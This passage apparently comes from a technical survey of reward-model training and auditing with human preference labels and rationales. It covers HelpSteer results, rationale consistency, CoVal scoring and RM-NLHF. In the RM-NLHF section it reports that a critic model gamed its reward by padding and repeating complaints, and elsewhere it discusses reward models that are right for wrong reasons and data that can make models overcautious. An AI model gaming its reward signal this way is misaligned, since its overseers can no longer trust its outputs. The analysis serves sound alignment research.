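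*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) proves that graded labels can carry more information than plain choices if they are right on average. Roughly, this means the probabilities the grades represent must average out to the true share of people who prefer A. Fixed values chosen by a developer may not meet this condition. Researchers could check whether they do by asking a larger group to judge a sample of pairs labeled "slightly better" and counting how many agree with the original choice.

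### A large but uncertain difference

The developer needs both numbers for the painkiller pair. With only strength, the scaled loss widens the gap without limit, as if the annotator were sure. With only confidence, the best gap is 0.85, but the pair gets no more weight than one in which an annotator is 70% sure that A is slightly easier to read.

One way to use both confidence and strength is to multiply the soft-target loss by the strength. With a strength of 3, the loss at a gap of 1 is 3 × 0.613 = 1.84. The best gap is still 0.85, because multiplying a curve by 3 doesn't move its lowest point. If the model starts out preferring B by 3 points, the pull towards A is about 2, compared with 0.65 without the multiplier. The annotator's doubt limits how far the scores move, and the possible harm determines the pair's weight relative to others. Neither HelpSteer collection includes stated confidence,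 so comparisons based on them can't show whether this combination works better than strength alone.

A gap of 0.85 could still mean either "probably much better" or "certainly a little better". *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability for each possible score. On a scale from 1 to 9, B could have a 70% chance of scoring 2 (if its dose is dangerous) and a 30% chance of scoring 9. The average is 4.1, but the probabilities show that B is unlikely to be mediocre.

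This format can also represent disagreement between annotators, but its training formula treats the two answers' scores as independent. If A has the opposite chances, the formula gives a 49% chance that A wins, 9% that B wins and 42% that they tie, but a tie is impossible because only one dose can match the leaflet. The paper's main results also count correct verdicts, so they give little evidence of whether the spread of scores matches real doubt or disagreement.

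If someone can look up the dose, they should still do so before training. The developer can then train on a strong preference with little remaining doubt.

### The HelpSteer2 comparison

Wang and colleagues tested the standard, margin and scaled losses on the same 6,766 training pairs, starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They repeated the test starting from a regression model they had trained to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings for single answers. The table gives the RewardBench scores.

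| Loss | From scratch | Started from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The regression model scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons. Training it on comparisons with the scaled loss added 0.7 points, while the margin loss added nothing and the standard loss lowered the score slightly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the scaled loss makes the best use of strength of preference.

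The differences were small, and no loss was best on every kind of question. Among models trained from scratch, the scaled loss did best on difficult chat comparisons, scoring 83.5 against 80.3 for the standard loss and 78.5 for the margin loss. The standard loss did best on reasoning, scoring 97.9 against 96.0 for the scaled loss and 94.8 for the margin loss, and the margin loss did best on safety.

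The researchers also used RewardBench to choose which results to report. For each variant, they tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of the model, and reported the best score. With so many attempts, luck could explain part of a lead of about one point. When they later removed 42 prompts that partly matched prompts in RewardBench, the best score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. This small change to the data lowered the score by 0.4 points, more than half of the scaled loss's 0.7-point lead over the margin loss.

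The advantage almost disappeared when Wang and colleagues used the three losses for direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot without a reward model. On Arena Hard, where a language model judges answers to 500 difficult prompts, the chatbots scored 52.8 (standard), 52.6 (margin) and 52.9 (scaled), each with an uncertainty of almost 3 points either way.

### What later work adopted

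Wang and colleagues chose the scaled loss for *HelpSteer3-Preference* based on the earlier comparison. They called RewardBench "no longer relevant" because the best models already scored above 95% and because the correct and incorrect answers to its mathematics questions were formatted differently, so a model could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. They switched to two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but did not compare the losses on them.

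Afsharrad and colleagues did so on RM-Bench. They trained three smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on each of the two HelpSteer collections. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of the six set-ups on RewardBench, but in only two of six on RM-Bench. These are the averages over the six set-ups:

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
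| Soft targets based on strength | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Learned thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 |

The last row is the researchers' own method, which learns from the data what range of score gaps corresponds to each grade of preference. Suppose it places "slightly better" between gaps of 0.5 and 1.5, and "much better" above 3. The probability of a "slightly better" label is then σ(gap − 0.5) − σ(gap − 1.5), which is 24% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 4. Training on a "slightly better" label therefore narrows the gap when it is too wide, which neither the margin loss nor the scaled loss can do. The probability of a "much better" label is σ(gap − 3), so the loss is identical to a margin loss with a margin of 3.

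Learned thresholds had the best averages, but they beat all three older methods in only seven of the twelve comparisons. Afsharrad and colleagues also trained for eight passes over the data, although Wang and colleagues had seen problems with a much larger model after one pass. Shorter training could change the ranking.

The method's more distinctive benefit is predicting how strong a preference is. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. For the best model trained with one of the three older losses and given thresholds afterwards, the corresponding figures were 16.1% and 48.7%.

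In one set-up, the researchers also trained a model with the standard loss. It made 433 errors on RewardBench, against 282 for the model trained with learned thresholds. When the standard model was wrong, it scored the wrong answer an average of 3.8 points above the right one, compared with 0.5 for the new method. Part of this difference may be due to scale, because the new method penalises large thresholds and so keeps all its scores closer together.

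### Judges that predict how people divide

A reward model can also state directly what share of people would prefer each answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to do this in two ways, with the same budget of 50,000 labels for each:

1. **Many labels per pair.** Ten labels on each of 5,000 pairs give an estimated share, such as 70% for A. The judge learns to write that number.
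2. **One label per pair.** For each of 50,000 pairs, the judge writes a probability and receives a reward based on the Brier score, 1 − (p − y)². Here *p* is the probability it gave to B, and *y* is 1 if the label is B and 0 if it is A.

A single label doesn't show how people divide over a pair. But the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so over many similar pairs a judge scores best by giving the actual share of people who prefer each option.

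The second way worked better. A judge based on Gemma-2-9B and trained this way matched the majority verdict on 87.1% of test pairs, compared with 83.1% for the first way and 80.7% for the untrained model's own probabilities. When the answers were swapped, it gave the same verdict 89.3% of the time, up from 79.6% for the untrained model. Li and colleagues recommend spending a fixed budget on more pairs with one label each. However, their comparison changed both the training method and the data, so it can't show how much of the gain came from having more pairs.

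The predicted shares were still typically off by about 28 percentage points (the square root of the reported average squared error). Temperature scaling, which applies the same adjustment to all of a model's probabilities to make them less extreme, brought the untrained Gemma model to about 29 points. Its calibration error, which measures the gap between stated probabilities and actual rates, was slightly lower than the trained judge's, at 0.083 against 0.088. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the other model tested, training was clearly better, at 0.102 against 0.153. Because temperature scaling takes little compute, it is worth trying before training.

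Gemini-2.5-Flash produced all of these labels, including those in the test. Li and colleagues had it answer as randomly chosen personas to produce variety. The judges therefore learned how one language model's answers vary across personas, which may differ from how real people disagree.

The researchers tested the trained Gemma judge against human labels on 1,000 pairs that three experts had each judged. It matched the experts' majority verdict 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Their F1 scores, which also reflect how evenly a judge handles the possible verdicts, were nearly equal at 62.2% and 61.8%. This test checks only the verdict. Researchers would need many human labels on each pair to find out whether a predicted 70% means that seven people in ten agree.

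### Dropping close pairs

Developers can also leave weak preferences out of training, which is the simplest option. It makes sense because people repeat slight preferences less reliably than strong ones, and because wrong labels on close pairs harmed Wu's reward models most.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* contains some direct evidence. When Wang and colleagues put back the 10% of pairs on which annotators had disagreed most, their best RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Using every annotator's vote instead of only the three closest lowered it further, to 92.3. But they reported no version that put back the near-ties, so the result supports dropping disputed pairs more than dropping slight preferences. RewardBench also accepts only one answer for each pair, so recognising that people disagree does not raise a model's score.

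Filtering can also make a preference look more widely shared than it is. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, and the developer keeps a pair only if all three of its annotators agree. All three choose A 34.3% of the time and B 2.7% of the time, so the filter keeps 37% of such pairs, and 93% of those favour A. The corresponding score gap between A and B is 2.5, three times the 0.85 that matches the 70% preference. A chatbot trained on these scores would treat B as the choice of about 7% of people, when 30% prefer it.

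Losing minority views matters most on questions where people differ for good reasons, such as how blunt a medical answer should be. Keeping these pairs with only a majority label also loses the disagreement, because the standard loss treats a 6–4 vote for A the same as a 10–0 vote. With a soft target of 60%, the loss is lowest when A scores 0.41 higher than B, which preserves the information that many people prefer B.

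Developers who drop close pairs from training should still test on them and report those results separately. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, reports 72.8% accuracy for its reward model, but only on clear preferences.

| What the records show | What to do in training |
|---|---|
| Strong preference, high confidence | Keep the pair and weight it by strength |
| Strong preference, low confidence, and someone can check the facts | Check before training, as with the painkiller dose |
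| Strong preference, low confidence, and nobody can check | Use the confidence as a soft target and weight it by strength |
| Slight preference, high confidence | Keep the pair with a low weight |
| Slight preference, low confidence, one annotator | Get a second opinion or drop the pair |
| Annotators divide and their reasons are valid | Keep the pair, with the share of votes as a soft target |
| Annotators divide because they read the instructions differently | Rewrite the instructions and label the pair again |
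| Annotators find the answers equally good | Use a target of 50%, or drop the pair if the loss needs a winner |

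## Auditing reward models and assistants against human reasons

Comparing a reward model's reasons with annotators' reasons can show where the model reached a correct verdict for bad reasons. Auditors can also use people's reasons to check a finished chatbot's answers, and they can search the preference data for patterns that could teach a model unintended habits.

| What auditors check | What they compare it with |
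|---|---|
| A reward model's written reasons | Atomic points from annotators' comments |
| A chatbot's answers | Criteria that people wrote and rated |
| The labels in a preference dataset | Written principles, or patterns in the winning answers |

### Matching reasons one to one

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, measure rationale consistency, the share of the human atomic points that a model's own reasons recover. They do this in four steps:

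1. The model under test compares two answers, lists its reasons from most to least important, and gives a verdict.
2. A second language model, the matcher, compares those reasons with the human points. A full match scores 1, a missing or contradicted point scores 0, and partial matches score 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Calling an answer "illogical" without saying where earns nothing.
3. Each of the model's reasons can count towards only one human point. Among the possible pairings, the one with the highest total counts.
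4. The researchers divide that total by the number of human points and average the result over all comparisons.

Suppose a model gives two reasons for rejecting the painkiller answer with the wrong dose. The matcher might score them like this:

| Human point | "B gives twice the safe dose, which could hurt someone" | "B may give readers false confidence" |
|---|---|---|
| B's daily maximum is too high | 1 | 0 |
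| Taking that much could cause harm | 1 | 0.25 |

The best pairing matches the first reason to the dose and the second to the harm, so the model scores (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.63. Without the one-to-one rule, it would score 1. The rule prevents a model from getting credit for several points with one broad complaint. But this model also loses credit for a point it clearly raised, because it put both objections in one sentence.

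In the advertisement example, o3 scored 0.75 and o3-mini scored 0. The only human point o3 missed was a complaint about hashtags in the first answer.

In another published case, a story gave the name Hinata to both a dragon and a human character. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote only that the story "has a Hinata dragon", which earned partial credit of 0.25 for the human complaint about confusing characters. The model missed the other two points, so it scored 0.25 / 3 = 8.3%. A version of DeepSeek-R1 explained the confusion, made the other two points and scored 100%.

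### What the models scored

Wang and colleagues tested 19 language models on 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons. The best scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. o3-mini chose the right answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro gave similar verdicts, but Flash also scored much lower on rationale consistency. The models were current in late 2025, so newer ones may score differently.

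The researchers fixed the number of reasons each model could give, for example at five, so that models couldn't score higher by writing longer lists. A model limited to five reasons can recover at most five points from a seven-point human list, a score of 0.71. The average human list has 4.37 points, so the limit explains only a small part of the low scores.

Using Qwen3 Plus or DeepSeek-R1 as the matcher made almost no difference to the scores, with an R² of 0.983 (1 would mean that one set of scores predicts the other perfectly). But both matchers are language models and could reject the same valid paraphrase, an error that only people reading the matches would notice.

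The results on creative writing are better evidence, because different annotators supplied the reasons. The models ranked in much the same order on CW-Atomic as on HelpSteer3, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The rankings also differed in believable ways. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place in creative writing.

The paper calls a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". Most AI safety researchers use that term for a more specific and more alarming case, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that it can pursue its own later. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, which the paper cites, is about that possibility. o3-mini's praise for emoji is not evidence of it, because a model can pick up a shortcut without having any goal to hide.

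### Correct verdicts with flawed critiques

Another Alibaba team measured the same problem differently. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted how often a correct verdict came with a flawed critique, meaning one that didn't resemble the human critique closely enough. On HelpSteer3 comparisons, this happened in 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44.24% of those from a small model trained specifically as a generative reward model. In mathematics, the researchers almost never found a correct answer with invalid reasoning.

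In one example, the user asks what caused the French Revolution. The reward model picks the right answer, but its explanation is that both answers are factually correct and the first is better structured. The human annotator had objected that the second answer blames the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness. This is worse than leaving something out, because the model rated the second answer accurate when the annotator had found it inaccurate.

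Gemini 2.5 Pro judged how closely each critique resembled the human one, including when the critique was its own. The researchers checked this kind of judging on 49 critiques they had labelled as correct or incorrect. They also had a language model decide whether a critique was correct without comparing it with the human one. The table shows how often each method gave the right result.

| Judge | Without the comparison | Comparing the main points with the human critique |
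|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 73% |

Human reasons therefore made these audits much more reliable, and without them the weakest judge did worse than chance. Even 92% accuracy means four errors in 49, and with a sample this small the true error rate could be from about 3% to 19%. If it is near 19%, judging errors could account for much of the 26.10%.

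### When a missed reason isn't a mistake

Both measures use the human reasons as an answer key, but annotators leave out valid reasons. In the case about Margaret Thatcher and hypnosis, DeepSeek-R1 preferred the answer that people had rejected and scored 0%. It got no credit for correctly noting that this answer addresses the mix-up over the minister's name, because GPT-5 had left that point off the human list. DeepSeek-R1's other reasons were weaker, and its verdict may still have been wrong.

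Some points on a human list are also debatable or inexact. Many social media advertisements use hashtags, so o3 didn't reason badly by ignoring them. The expert also faults the first answer for exceeding 100 characters. Its first, second and fourth advertisements do, but its third has only 90.

The lists contain only faults, but the models that Wang and colleagues trained are instructed to give specific reasons and aren't told that only faults will count. A model that gives good reasons in the form of praise may therefore score lower than one that points out faults.

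Rationale consistency, however, does little to penalize false reasons. It measures recall, so it counts how many of the human reasons the model gave and ignores the model's other reasons. A model could identify the wrong dose and its danger, falsely add that answer A recommends a pharmacist, and still score 100%. To catch invented claims, an auditor has to check the unmatched reasons against the two answers.

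A model's score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would score. Suppose two answers differ in ten valid and equally noticeable ways, and the human list contains five of them. A second expert who names five of the ten at random will recover half of the list on average, a score of 0.5, without making a mistake. The model's 0.4 would look respectable next to that score, but poor if experts usually recovered 0.9.

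Researchers could estimate the baseline without collecting new data. Wang and colleagues' published examples show separate comments from three evaluators for each comparison. An auditor could make the list from two evaluators' comments and score the third's comments against it, using the same matcher and limit on the number of reasons. Scoring reasons from an unrelated comparison would show what score to expect by chance.

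The difference between o3's and o3-mini's scores is more convincing than either score on its own. Both models were scored using the same lists, so omissions from the lists can't easily explain why one recovered about half as much as the other.

Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the model's written reasons produced its verdict. To test this on the painkiller pair, an auditor can swap the two doses and change nothing else. If the model still prefers A, its verdict didn't depend on the dose, even if its written reasons cited it.

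### Scoring a chatbot against people's criteria

An assistant's answers can be audited without asking the assistant for reasons, because criteria such as those in CoVal describe the answer itself. Hitzig and colleagues calculate what each criterion contributes when an answer meets it:

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^¼

They add the contributions and divide by the highest achievable total. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria with more raters, but the weight grows slowly. A criterion with sixteen raters gets only twice the weight of a criterion with one, because 16^¼ = 2. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones.

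| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Average alone | CoVal | Sum of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given to participants | +6 | 16 | 6 | 12 | 96 |
| Added by one participant | +10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

One participant's own criterion therefore counts almost as much as one that 16 people rated +6 on average. If two participants separately write the same criterion and each give it +10, it adds 20 points in total. This can easily happen because the full dataset keeps near-duplicates. In the basic income example, an answer that describes one trial can score several times for it.

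Negative criteria subtract points. Suppose the list also includes something to avoid, which 16 people rated −4 on average. An answer that does this loses 8 points. If the answer also meets the +6 criterion but not the +10 one, its total is 12 − 8 = 4 out of a possible 22, or 18%.

The shorter version of CoVal needs no weights. An answer's score is the share of criteria it meets.

### Does the score predict what people prefer?

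Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the questions. Of the 982 participants, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new. Each person ranked three answers to a question:

- the answer that the original participants had ranked highest
- a rewrite of it that added up to three of the criteria
- a rewrite with the same number of revisions, aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity

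When two answers had different scores and the participant preferred one of them, it was the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on 75% of pairs for the full version and 76% for the short one.

The two results are compatible, because no score can predict everyone's choice when people disagree. Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer in every pair. A score that identifies the majority's favourite in 75% of pairs will match individual choices 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of the time. The CoVal scores therefore predict the average preference better than any one person's.

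Larger differences in score predicted preferences more reliably, while small ones predicted them little better than chance. A narrow lead on a single question therefore gives a developer only weak evidence of a preference.

The published rates combine all three comparisons between the answers. The most informative is between the two rewrites, since both were revised the same number of times and only one used the criteria. If people preferred revised answers to unrevised ones, and revision also raised the scores, the combined rate would look good even if the criteria contributed little.

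The results on the original answers give some reason for doubt. The scores matched the crowd on only 61% of pairs for the full version and 58% for the short one, even though the same people had written the criteria after seeing those answers. The original answers also covered a wider range of scores, which should have made the pairs easier to predict. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two sets of answers are too different to compare directly, but the lower rates may be a better guide to ordinary answers not written with the criteria in mind.

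### Comparing the GPT-5 models

The researchers then scored five OpenAI models: chat and thinking versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and an internal "helpful-only" GPT-5 that complies more often with harmful requests. All scored well above 50%, which on the short version means they met more than two of the four criteria on average. The thinking versions scored higher than the chat versions, and the helpful-only model scored lowest.

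Because the score is a sum of separate criteria, an auditor can see where a difference comes from. In one example, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The published grades are:

| Criterion | GPT-5 Chat | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage unconditional love for the child | 0 | 1 |
| Keep a neutral tone and avoid personal opinions | 1 | 1 |
| Affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones | 1 | 1 |
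| Include three conversation starters and a short script | 0 | 1 |

If a reader removes the first criterion because they think it imposes someone else's values, GPT-5 Thinking still leads GPT-5 Chat, with three out of three against two out of three.

The grades need checking too. GPT-5 Chat's answer received full credit for affirming that same-sex relationships are equally legitimate, but it never does so. It urges kindness and leaves a blank for the family's own belief. The second and third criteria are also in tension, although the short version was supposed to contain only compatible criteria.

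All-or-nothing grading can hide partial successes. When a user wanted to use forged documents to adopt a child from Guatemala, GPT-5 Chat called the plan child trafficking and document fraud, and said it was dangerous for the child and "illegal everywhere". It received no credit for explaining the illegality and risks, presumably because it didn't mention criminal penalties.

In both examples, GPT-5 Thinking's answer was also much longer. Longer answers can meet more criteria, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that developers who train for a high score may get wordy answers that meet the criteria only superficially. A high score also means agreement with about 1,000 participants, some of whose wishes may conflict with safety or with other people's values.

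### What changed in OpenAI's Model Spec

CoVal's criteria came from the 2025 study in which OpenAI compared public opinion with its Model Spec. Participants judged answers without reading the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

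GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec, as OpenAI acknowledges. The 80% therefore doesn't measure agreement with the Spec alone. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributed.

OpenAI drafted changes in two ways. A reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed edits, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. Separately, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher recognised from one conversation that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference.

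After an internal review, OpenAI said it would include some proposals in the next release of the Spec. It deferred others and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible. Some proposals only clarified wording that already meant what participants wanted, while others would have changed a principle. Reviewers also considered risks that people can't see when they judge one answer at a time, such as mass political persuasion. OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules.

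The study therefore led to edits, but it didn't show that OpenAI's models then behaved more as participants wished. To find out, OpenAI would have to show people the proposed rules and answers from a model that follows them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* attributes later revisions to public feedback, users' needs and the models' new capabilities, so a later change on one of the disputed subjects may not have come from this study.

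### Checking labels against principles

An audit of a model can also trace a fault back to its training labels. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examines how much freedom annotators have when they apply principles, and compares it to a judge's discretion. The paper sorts pairs of answers into three cases, illustrated here with three principles: be helpful, avoid harm, and refer people to experts.

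| Case | Example | What annotators have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer and none opposes it | "911" against "You should call the emergency telephone number" | Nothing, since the principles favour "911" |
| Conflict: principles favour different answers | "Take an aspirin" against "See a doctor" | Which principle matters more |
| Indifference: no principle favours either answer | Two answers equally good on all three | Everything |

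The researchers applied 21 principles to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another public collection of safety comparisons. GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in only 15% to 20% of pairs. The table shows how often each annotator or model chose against the principles' consensus when there was one.

| Who chose | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
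|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% |

Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Annotators who compared the PKU-SafeRLHF answers for helpfulness went against the consensus in 20.0% of cases, and those who compared them for safety did so in 14.0%.

The 28.9% is better understood as a list of labels to review than as a set of choices that were all arbitrary. A single principle is enough for a consensus if the other 20 favor neither response, and GPT-4o may have misjudged that one. GPT-4o's near-perfect score mostly shows that it agrees with itself. The 21 principles came from a separate project, and Anthropic largely let the HH-RLHF annotators use their own intuitions about what was harmful, so some may have had a good reason that isn't among the principles.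 Written reasons would help separate the mistakes from the defensible choices.

For response pairs where principles conflict, the researchers estimated how much weight annotators give each principle, using the formula that reward models use to turn score gaps into probabilities. If "reject cruelty" has a weight 1 point above "be helpful", annotators side with it in 73% of conflicts between them. The HH-RLHF annotators gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and little to helpfulness, obedience and free speech. These priorities suit data that Anthropic collected to reduce harm, but a developer who used only this data could expect an overcautious model.

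The researchers' reward models, trained on HH-RLHF, learned much of this order. The 21 principles form 210 pairs, and the Llama-based reward model ranked about 30 of them (14.3%) in the opposite order from people. The chatbot trained with that reward model reversed 71.2% of the pairs, about as many as before the training (69.0%). Buyl and colleagues conclude that annotators' priorities may not pass from the reward model to the chatbot.

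The chatbot result is hard to interpret, however, because the researchers had the chatbot choose between two given answers and didn't examine the answers it wrote itself. On HH-RLHF, it disagreed with the consensus in 67.3% of cases, which is worse than chance, so it may have handled the comparison task badly. Reinforcement learning could have changed the answers it writes without making it better at comparing answers.

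### Finding preferences that nobody listed

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives principles from preference data so that people can inspect them for bias. This can reveal preferences that the writers of a fixed list of principles didn't think of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) do something similar with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes complex data with a few active features at a time.

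They first turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. The autoencoder learns 32 features that capture how answers in the dataset tend to differ, and about four are active for a typical pair. GPT-5 describes each feature in words, based on five pairs with high values for it. Another model then applies the description to 300 more pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if that model can't reproduce its values better than chance. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

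The datasets turned out to contain quite different preferences. These are some of the features, with the change in win rate in percentage points:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, votes by users of a public website | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment, comparisons meant to reflect varied values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
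| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

A developer who combines LMArena with HH-RLHF therefore trains a model both against and in favour of refusing. Such conflicts are easy to miss when each dataset records only which response won.

The first steps need no labels, so developers can take them before paying annotators. Annotators can't express a preference about a quality unless some pair of answers differs on it. PRISM's answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the chatbot engaged with the subject at all, while Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as whether they recommended practical steps or a change of mindset.

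Part of Community Alignment includes annotators' explanations, which the method never used. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in the same pair. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features. Rationale consistency needs a similar chance baseline. Correcting for chance as kappa does gives a match of (60.4 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3) = 41%. The features therefore reflect some of what annotators say they care about but miss a lot, and some explanations may be incomplete or wrong.

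The researchers point out that a feature that predicts choices doesn't necessarily cause them. Annotators who reject answers about sustainability may dislike the subject, or they may dislike getting advice on it when they only wanted a hotel. Written reasons can help distinguish these two explanations.

The method can also barely detect whether an answer is factually correct. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The two painkiller answers differ only in a number, so their embeddings would be almost the same, and the audit would miss an important difference that a person with the leaflet would catch.

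Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to the internals of reward models. *SAFER* (2025) extracts features from a reward model trained on safety comparisons and uses them to find suspicious training pairs. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models rely too much on unstable features, and uses those features to detect unreliable preferences without retraining. These methods don't depend on a model's own explanations, but someone still has to decide whether a feature is a legitimate reason for preferring an answer.

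LMArena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, safety on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the reward-model benchmark, rose by 37% with no loss in general performance. Relabelling overrules the people who voted, which is easy to defend when the winning answer is toxic. But if a user voted against a chatbot for refusing a harmless question about medicine, the vote should stand. Recording a reason with each vote would let the developer tell these cases apart.

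## Training reward models on human reasons

An audit can show that a generative reward model reaches correct verdicts for poor reasons. Developers who have annotators' reasons can also try to correct this through training. The simplest method is to train the model to imitate the reasons the annotators wrote. In more recent methods, the model explains its verdict in its own words and receives a reward when its points match the annotators'.

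### Imitating annotators

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained several versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to compare answers. One learned to write an annotator's full justification, ending with a verdict such as "Response 1 is better than Response 2". Another learned to write only that verdict, and a third only the number of the better response. The table gives their RewardBench scores. The overall score also includes easy chat comparisons, on which all the versions did well.

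| What the model learned to write | Overall | Difficult chat | Safety | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification and verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Verdict sentence only | 88.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Number of the better response only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Nothing (the untrained model) | 84.0 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |

The model trained only on verdicts beat the one trained on human reasons by 1.9 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that letting a model work out for itself why one answer is better is more effective than having it follow human explanations.

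But the reasons seem to account for little of the gap. Removing them and keeping the verdict sentence raised the overall score by only 0.3 points. The other 1.6 points are the difference between two models that both learned without reasons. The reasons raised the score on difficult chat comparisons, which resemble the training data most closely, from 78.7 to 82.2. They lowered the safety score by 2.5 points, and these annotators' explanations offered less guidance on safety.

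Imitation is still an inefficient way to learn from reasons. The training loss counts every word, and the average justification has about 80, of which only one or two determine the verdict. A model can lower its loss a lot by sounding like an annotator. It may also learn to make claims it can't support. The annotator in the painkiller example wrote "B's daily maximum looks wrong" after remembering a figure from the packet. A model that copies this sentence learns that people write such things about doses, but not which doses are wrong.

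A pair of answers can also have several good justifications. Training on up to three per pair, instead of one, raised the overall score from 86.1 to 88.1.

Wang and colleagues caution that they had only about 6,600 pairs with free-form reasons, and that more structured reasons might work better. A later test in *EnGRICH* gave mixed results. Li and colleagues trained two smaller models to imitate 12,000 human critiques from HelpSteer3. One model's average score on seven benchmarks fell from 62.9% to 61.4%, and the other's rose from 63.1% to 65.2%.

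### A bonus for making the same points

Reinforcement learning lets the model use its own words. The model writes several critiques of the same pair, each with a verdict, and a program gives each critique a reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares each reward with the group's average and makes above-average critiques more likely.

If only the verdict counts, a group in which every verdict is correct teaches the model nothing, because all the rewards are equal.

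In January 2026, a team at Alibaba proposed a remedy called RM-NLHF, after the title of their paper, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Wang and colleagues set the reward as follows:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is correct
- 1 + λ if the verdict is correct and the critique matches the human one well enough

The developer sets the size of the bonus, λ, between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 1 and the model writes eight critiques of one pair, all with correct verdicts, and three earn the bonus. The average reward is 1.375, so those three are 0.625 above it and the other five are 0.375 below. Because the rewards differ, the model can learn from the pair even though it already gets the verdict right.

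To decide on the bonus, GPT-5-mini extracts the main points from both critiques, ignoring minor complaints, and compares them. The measure is F1, which here equals twice the number of matches divided by the total number of points in the two critiques. If the human made three points and the model made four, two of which match, F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. The bonus requires more than 0.5, so this critique earns it. With one more unmatched point, F1 would fall to 4/8 and the critique would not earn the bonus.

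Wang and colleagues first based the reward on recall, the share of the human points that the model found. The model wrote more and more complaints, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. They then used F1, which penalizes padding, but in long training runs the model began to repeat the same complaint. So they told the matcher to check for repetition before comparing anything.

There is little evidence that the matcher works. In the researchers' check on 49 critiques, GPT-5-mini was right 86% of the time, so its true error rate could be from about 6% to 27%. Training also pushes a model towards whatever the matcher overrates, as the repeated complaints showed, so the matcher may become less accurate during training than it was on a fixed sample.

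### Predicting the bonus where no human wrote a reason

RM-NLHF's full training set has 164,062 pairs, but only 36,255 have human critiques. In a trial where half of the HelpSteer3 pairs kept their critiques, offering the bonus on those pairs and rewarding only the verdict on the rest did worse than rewarding only the verdict on every pair. Wang and colleagues blame the conflict between the two kinds of reward.

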